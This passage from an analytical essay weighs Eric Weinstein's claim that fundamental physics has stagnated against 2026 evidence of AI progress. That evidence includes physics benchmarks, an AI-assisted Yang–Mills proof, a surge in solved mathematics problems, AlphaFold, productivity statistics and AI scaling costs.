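In the Diary Of A CEO interview, Weinstein was more cautious about timing than this may suggest. He predicted that AI was "almost certainly going to transform the economy", but his example of something that had already happened came from biology. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Researchers had struggled for decades to predict the shape from the chain, and AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, can now do this for most proteins. Weinstein complained that people were so busy waiting for AGI that they had missed this advance.

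He also told listeners that "every occupation that is named is over", and that radiologists would be among the first to lose their jobs. That prediction calls for some caution, because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet American hospitals were still short of them when Weinstein spoke. Reading scans is repetitive, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the result. Weinstein allowed for some of this, since he expected the law to keep human lawyers employed for quite some time.

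He thought AI would remain weak where data were scarce, such as with proteins that have no known relatives. More recent results make this limit look less firm. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test built from physicists' unpublished findings, each of which would take a leading expert about a day to work out. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved nearly 90 per cent of them. Weinstein could say that such calculations are still repetitive because they combine familiar steps in new ways. But if "repetitive" covers most of a theoretical physicist's working day, it can no longer be used to identify which jobs are safe.

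### Friedberg's objection

In August 2026 Weinstein discussed the stagnation on All-In, a podcast hosted by technology investors. Co-host David Friedberg objected that physics and materials science had led to modern computing, and therefore to AI. If so, it makes little sense to say that physical science stalled while computing advanced quickly.

Weinstein can hardly reject the premise, since he told Fridman in 2019 that physicists had created the transistor, the tiny switch used to build computer chips, and that nearly everything powering the economy came out of physics. But he has conceded that only some sciences may have stalled, which lets him separate new fundamental theory from new uses of old theory. Engineers designed today's chips with quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the 1920s, and nothing in a data centre depends on an equation of fundamental physics discovered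 after 1973.

This protects the claim about fundamental theory but concedes much of the wider one. Physicists have found important new effects without changing the basic equations. In 1988 Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg separately discovered that the electrical resistance of very thin layers of magnetic metal changes sharply in a magnetic field. Within ten years manufacturers were using the effect to read data from hard disks. The most advanced chips now depend on machines that fire lasers at droplets of molten tin to make extreme ultraviolet light. Physical technology of this kind has improved greatly since the 1970s, even if each improvement takes more researchers than the last.

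Physicists contributed ideas to AI as well as hardware. In 1982 John Hopfield used the mathematics of magnetic materials to design a network that could store and recover patterns. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton for work of this kind. Today's language models draw more on other research, but Hopfield's network is an example of how physics proved useful in a new field after the supposed stall.

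Friedberg's objection is strongest against Weinstein's claim that the economy faltered because scientific discovery did. Equations from the 1920s could still support a huge new industry a century later, so growth did not require new fundamental theory.

### The trash can corpus

Weinstein also suggested in 2026 that AI might help end the stall in physics. He thinks a model trained on prestigious journals will pick up a field's judgments along with its facts. If the journals treat string theory as the best route to a unified theory and ignore its rivals, the model will tend to do the same. But a user could tell the model to assume string theory is a false trail and then have it search the ideas physicists dismissed, which Weinstein calls the "trash can corpus". He warned that China might run such a search privately.

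An imperfect search could still be useful. In the earlier example, referees turned down 990 radical ideas, of which 10 were right. Suppose a model picks out 90 per cent of the right ideas and mistakenly picks out 5 per cent of the wrong ones:

9 right + 49 wrong = 58 ideas

About one in six of the chosen ideas would be right, compared with one in 99 before. Physicists could reasonably look through 58 ideas. But this works only if the model can tell good ideas from bad ones better than the referees could. If it has learned their prejudices, it might pick out 5 per cent of the good ideas and 5 per cent of the bad ones, and the odds would not improve.

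Weinstein is probably too worried about prestigious journals. As Kagan-Kans notes, language models learn from the whole internet, which includes preprints, blogs and decades of attacks on string theory. They are likely to miss the ideas that nobody posted. Those ideas also have the least data, and Weinstein said in 2025 that AI performs badly where there is little data.

Many neglected ideas in physics aren't lost. The Pati–Salam model, which came up in the All-In interview, is a 1974 theory that treats leptons, such as the electron, as closely related to quarks. Physicists know it well and still publish papers on it. It requires new particles that experimenters have not found, and rereading the old papers won't show whether those particles exist.

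AI can help with the mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, checked an AI proof that part of existing particle theory is mathematically well defined. They write that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but experts still have to decide whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". A rejected theory would also have to match observations, because a mathematically consistent theory can still be wrong about nature.

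Sometimes a good theory seems to fail that test at first. Weinstein reminded Fridman that Paul Dirac's equation for the electron implied a positively charged partner, when the only known positive particle was the proton, which is far too heavy. Experimenters found the right particle, the positron, in 1932. A model searching the trash can would need to recognise cases like Dirac's among many theories that fail because they are wrong. In 2019 Weinstein doubted that any set of rules could sort promising heretics from people who waste everyone's time. He thought it took scientists who knew the people involved, so he would now need to explain why a model could do it.

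The warning about China is reasonable but not specific to China. Telling a model to ignore string theory takes almost no effort, and anyone with access to a good model can try it. A government's main advantage would be that it could pay for secret experiments to test the results.

### New physics as a danger

Weinstein wants the stall to end, but he also thinks it may have protected humanity, because he believes new physics would bring weapons, energy and propulsion together. Nuclear fission did roughly this. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, and the United States used it in bombs in 1945. By early 1955 it was also supplying electricity to a Soviet power grid and driving an American submarine.

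He had been making a related argument for years. He told Bartlett that within six months in 1952 and 1953, people had tested the first full-scale hydrogen device and worked out the structure of DNA, and that our wisdom had not grown to match. Yet in the same interview he said, "Physics is the only thing that's going to get your future". Everyone shares one atmosphere, so a bad enough war or disease could reach all of us, and he doubts that rockets as we know them can take people far enough away. He hopes new physics will show a way around the speed-of-light limit.

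These two views are compatible, but the order of events matters. A new theory that led to a weapon before a starship would increase the danger while everyone was still on Earth. A new theory might also have no practical use, like the discovery of quarks, so the claim that the stall protected us assumes that the missing physics would have been usable. Weinstein has wondered whether someone steered physics away from productive work. Preventing such a danger would be a motive for doing so, but that is not evidence that anyone did.

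The same worry supports another of Weinstein's complaints, that companies should not be selling AI as a consumer product. If a model could find dangerous physics among rejected ideas, every customer could look for it. For now, a customer who wanted to do harm could probably do more with known biology than with unknown physics, so the case for restricting some uses of AI doesn't depend on the trash can corpus. But restriction would have a drawback that Weinstein should recognise. If only a few companies and government laboratories could use the strongest models, closed groups would decide which scientific ideas were taken seriously, and that is much of what he objects to in the DISC.

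## Does recent AI progress count against the stagnation claim?

AI has greatly sped up mathematics and helped some of the natural sciences, but it has not yet changed the basic equations of physics. Weinstein's narrowest claim therefore still holds, while his broader claim about science outside computing looks weaker than it did in 2019. The results are harder to reconcile with his explanations, since AI is reviving some neglected ideas and may also be making academic careers less secure.

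### Skill within known physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) is the best measurement of what AI can do in theoretical physics. The team asked experts for research problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, they changed the conditions of a calculation in one of their recent papers so that the published answer would not help. The team gave the resulting 50 problems, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes, to AI agents, which are language models that can also run programs and search the web.

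One problem was to adapt a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions to four dimensions. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru who helped organise the test, needed about a day to solve it, although he had co-written the original paper. Some of the weaker models simply used the five-dimensional formulas.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each. The earlier score of nearly 90 per cent came from the first marking. When the team asked the experts about the mistakes, most turned out to be errors in the human solutions. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now sends Astra one of his old papers every day, and that it has comments on nearly all of them.

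Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because a solver uses known techniques to extend a known result. None required a new theory. The one that Astra missed supplied a curve and required finding an equation that would produce it, which is closer to how physicists find laws than most of the other problems were. But it was only one problem, and its solution involved some play on the wording.

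Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, came closer to testing how well AI can work on new theories. They changed the theoretical conditions behind existing results and asked five models what would follow. The models scored between 19 and 74 per cent on these 43 problems. The best model could usually work out the consequences of a change that somebody else had chosen, but the results don't show whether it could choose a good change itself.

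The proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory that OpenAI released the same month is a much bigger achievement but has the same limitation. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the original equations in 1954, and the quantum version became the core of the Standard Model's account of the strong force. Since the 1970s physicists have calculated with it by replacing space and time with a grid of points and making the grid finer. Nobody had proved that a consistent four-dimensional theory remains when the spacing shrinks to zero. The AI proof shows this for the "pure" theory, which contains the carriers of the force but no quarks. A computer checked the proof, and the expert committee of Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted it.

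The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and physicists see it mainly as firm support for something they already assumed, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. A proof that the theory was inconsistent would have changed physics far more. The other half of the problem, showing that the theory's lightest particles must have mass, was still open in late November.

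Huxiu also reports that, at the end of November 2026, AI had made no generally accepted major discovery in physics. Chandra and colleagues likewise say that agents working alone have not produced a notable breakthrough. This supports Weinstein's claim about the equations. It also makes it less likely that physics stalled mainly because theorists lacked the time or skill to calculate, since the new models should have started to free them by now. But a few months is a short trial, and physicists may need longer to work out what to do with so much calculating power.

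### Mathematics, proteins and hurricanes

Mathematics has changed much more. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models.

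That is more than 68 times the average rate of the previous 34 years. But the ranking favours famous problems, and problems usually become famous after someone states them clearly, which also makes them suitable for AI. The rate also couldn't last on this measure, because the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months. Progress would then depend on how quickly people or models came up with new questions worth answering.

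The progress extends beyond famous problems. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63 per cent of the results were full solutions and only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model did more than find exceptions. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick from his own work in the solutions to two very different problems. He calls those solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

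Sauer's example is relevant to the burden of knowledge, the idea that research slows because each generation has more to learn. A model trained on work in every field can apply a technique from one field in another without the years of study a researcher would need. If that burden was an important cause of the slowdown, AI should help a great deal.

Mathematics is an easy case, however, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the answer. This makes it the science most like software. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. That can take a long time. In 1940, the mathematician G. H. Hardy still described number theory as useless for war, and cryptographers began using it to protect messages in the 1970s.

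AlphaFold, the protein system that impressed Weinstein, is better evidence of progress in the physical world. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century, and Google DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that the citation measure Park's team used doesn't count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive, which is one more reason to be careful with the measure.

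Hurricane forecasting has improved in a similar way. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes another Google DeepMind model, whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. It was trained on past storms, so it too depended on decades of observation. The extra day is valuable to people who may have to evacuate, even if no one has discovered a new law of the atmosphere.

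Weinstein can still say that these gains came through computing, which he exempts. He would be right, but the exemption would then cover more and more of science. It made sense when computers mostly improved phones and offices. If they also improve biology and weather forecasting, the claim that everything else has stalled holds only where computers haven't yet helped. That still includes a lot of work, such as drug trials, which take years even though AI can predict a protein's shape in minutes.

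### Rejected ideas that came back

A recent paper offers a small test of the trash can corpus, Weinstein's name for the rejected ideas that AI might search. *AI and Chiral Fermions* (Woit, 2026) discusses a proof that the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig produced with heavy use of Astra while visiting OpenAI. The proof concerns the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. The grid method that works for the strong force has difficulty with this difference, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution in about fifty years.

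Craig lists nearly 60 references to proposals. He chose one by the physicist Martin Lüscher, who had worked out a simpler case in 1998, and extended it to some harder cases, including the Standard Model. Woit knows of only three other papers in the past 25 years that attempted this. He considers Craig's result a modest advance, still far from a complete theory.

Woit doubts that the approach will lead anywhere interesting. He says researchers largely abandoned it as unpromising, and that AI cannot rescue a complicated proposal that "was stalled for good reason". Weinstein distrusts this sort of expert judgment, but Woit is unlikely to be protecting the establishment, since he thinks our poor understanding of this very problem is central to the field's stagnation. He also admits he hasn't followed the details of the new proof.

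The case gives Weinstein some support, because AI helped to advance an idea that few people were working on. But Lüscher's work was published and well known to specialists, so it was neglected rather than suppressed. Craig, not the model, also chose the idea. AI mainly made an unfashionable project easier to pursue. If that becomes common, it will matter less whether experts are right about which projects are promising, since somebody can try the others anyway.

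Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, allow a larger test of Weinstein's thesis, though this argument is inferred from their history, not taken from him. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of the simplest networks, and interest fell. Researchers revived them in the 1980s, but they were out of favour again by the late 1990s. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered a network in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against the runner-up's 26 per cent, and most of the field took up neural networks within a few years.

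Weinstein could reasonably count neural networks as a valid idea that experts dismissed for decades. But any suppression failed, since Hinton had a university post and kept publishing while the field was out of favour, and a Canadian research institute began funding a programme under him in 2004. The sceptics also had a case, because the networks of the 1990s often did no better than rival methods. It took more data and faster chips for their advantages to become clear.

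The contest mattered because its score was hard to dispute. Quantum gravity has no comparable contest, so even a correct theory, once rejected, might stay rejected for much longer. The history of neural networks is therefore much less reassuring about fundamental physics, the field that worries Weinstein most, than about fields with good tests.

### Growth without more professors

If Weinstein is right about growth obligations, a return to fast growth should relieve the institutions that slow growth damaged. There are some signs of such a return. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour in American business was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This is faster than the growth of about 1.5 per cent in the years before 2019, but slower than the 2.8 per cent during the boom that ended in 1973.

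Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure of 3.6 per cent, the annual rate for that quarter alone. Together the two figures imply that productivity had grown at only about 1.6 per cent a year over the preceding three quarters. Quarterly figures are volatile, so one good quarter is weak evidence of an AI boom. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3 per cent, which is roughly what Weinstein would expect if the gains were still coming from software.

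National growth also wouldn't help universities much unless it gave them more posts. Meanwhile, AI is taking over work that universities used to give to beginners. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, but are no longer suitable if the aim is a new result. Huxiu reports that Raju has paused his intake of PhD students. Students who leave the calculations to AI may also not develop the intuition that physicists used to gain from doing them.

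Admitting fewer PhD students could solve the problem that Weinstein describes. If a professor trained two PhDs over 30 years, instead of the 7.8 typical in American engineering, the number of posts would need to grow by only about 2.3 per cent a year for both to become professors. It wouldn't need to grow if the professor trained only one. If AI replaces cheap student labour, universities will also have less reason to recruit more students than they can place. Smaller intakes won't help the people they have already trained, who could face fewer openings and stronger competition from machines.

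Raju's decision is also some evidence against the idea that institutions hide bad prospects from newcomers. But he is only one professor, and a university that depends on its doctoral students might behave differently.

### More Einsteins or more papers

Adam Brown, who leads a Google DeepMind team working on scientific reasoning and has taught general relativity at Stanford, is optimistic about what comes next. In his June 2026 lecture at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, Brown (2026) describes language models going from preschool level to beyond graduate level in about five years, and considers what will happen to theoretical physics if this continues. The headline of ifeng's *Hinton盛赞，Gemini核心贡献者演讲* (2026) sums up the forecast as billions of superhuman AI Einsteins. Brown has stopped writing physics papers because he would rather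 help build a machine that produces knowledge on an industrial scale.

The argument is attractive because software is easy to copy. If one model could do the work of a great physicist, a company could run thousands of copies, each trying a different idea. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard has made a more modest version of the forecast, predicting "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one", according to Physics World. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and is still entirely human.

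Einstein's career gives Brown some support. He developed general relativity largely by thinking about facts that other physicists also knew, and one of its first successes was explaining a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had reported in 1859. A new theory may not always need a new experiment. Physicists today have unexplained observations of neutrino masses and dark matter, and a good enough model might find a theory that fits them. Quantum gravity looks harder because physicists have no obvious unexplained observation like Mercury's drift to work from. Huxiu mentions a researcher who developed a new proposal with Astra's help, but no experiment or computer check can yet determine whether it is right.

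The pessimistic view starts from the rise in the number of papers. According to Huxiu, researchers posted about 30 per cent more papers on theoretical high-energy physics in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Woit noticed a similar rise, attributed it to language models, and said he had not heard of many significant results from it. He later discussed one impressive calculation, in which Claude worked out a particle collision to the precision a specialist had set as a challenge. The calculation cost one or two thousand dollars and applied known methods to a simplified theory that doesn't describe our universe.

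Narayanan and Kapoor, writing before the results of 2026, argue that this sort of growth could slow science. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when more are published, they stick to well-known work and original papers are harder to notice. If the number of papers rose by 30 per cent and the number of important ones stayed the same, the important share would fall by nearly a quarter. The growth in papers could therefore suppress good ideas much as Weinstein says the DISC does, even if no one were trying to protect an institution.

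They also worry that AI will keep weak theories in use by making them predict well. Astronomers once did this by hand, adding small circles to the planets' paths to preserve the theory that everything went round the Earth. AlphaFold poses a mild form of this risk, since it can predict a protein's shape without explaining how the chain folds.

The warning about attention is the more convincing of the two, but AI may also ease the problem it creates. Physicists already use models to search the literature and find mistakes in it, and models do not get tired. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to add errors to science, whereas Astra corrected several experts in Raju's test. But AI has not yet shown good taste. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked for new problems tend to focus on details that people find uninteresting. A system with that weakness would be bad at judging which of the extra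 papers deserve attention.

### What AI's own progress costs

AI may be repeating the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found in computer chips, where progress continued because firms kept spending more on it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had already described the diminishing returns in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a model's error in predicting text, L, falls slowly as the computing used to train it, C, increases:

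L ∝ C^(−0.05)

On this formula, ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. But a small drop in error can make a model much more useful, so the error rate is a poor measure of what the money buys. Part of the spending on computing is also a production cost, like factory machinery, and should not count as research effort.

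Improvement in methods is a fairer test of research productivity. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. But the number of people working on AI grew rapidly over the same period, so if the rate of improvement was roughly steady, each researcher was contributing a smaller share of it. By the economists' definition, research productivity was probably falling even as the field advanced faster than almost any other.

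Progress can speed up even as research productivity falls. If AI multiplied the effective number of researchers by ten while research productivity halved, progress would be five times as fast. This works only where the extra researchers can get the evidence they need. For example, DESI took five years to survey the sky, and even a million AI physicists would have had to wait for the data.
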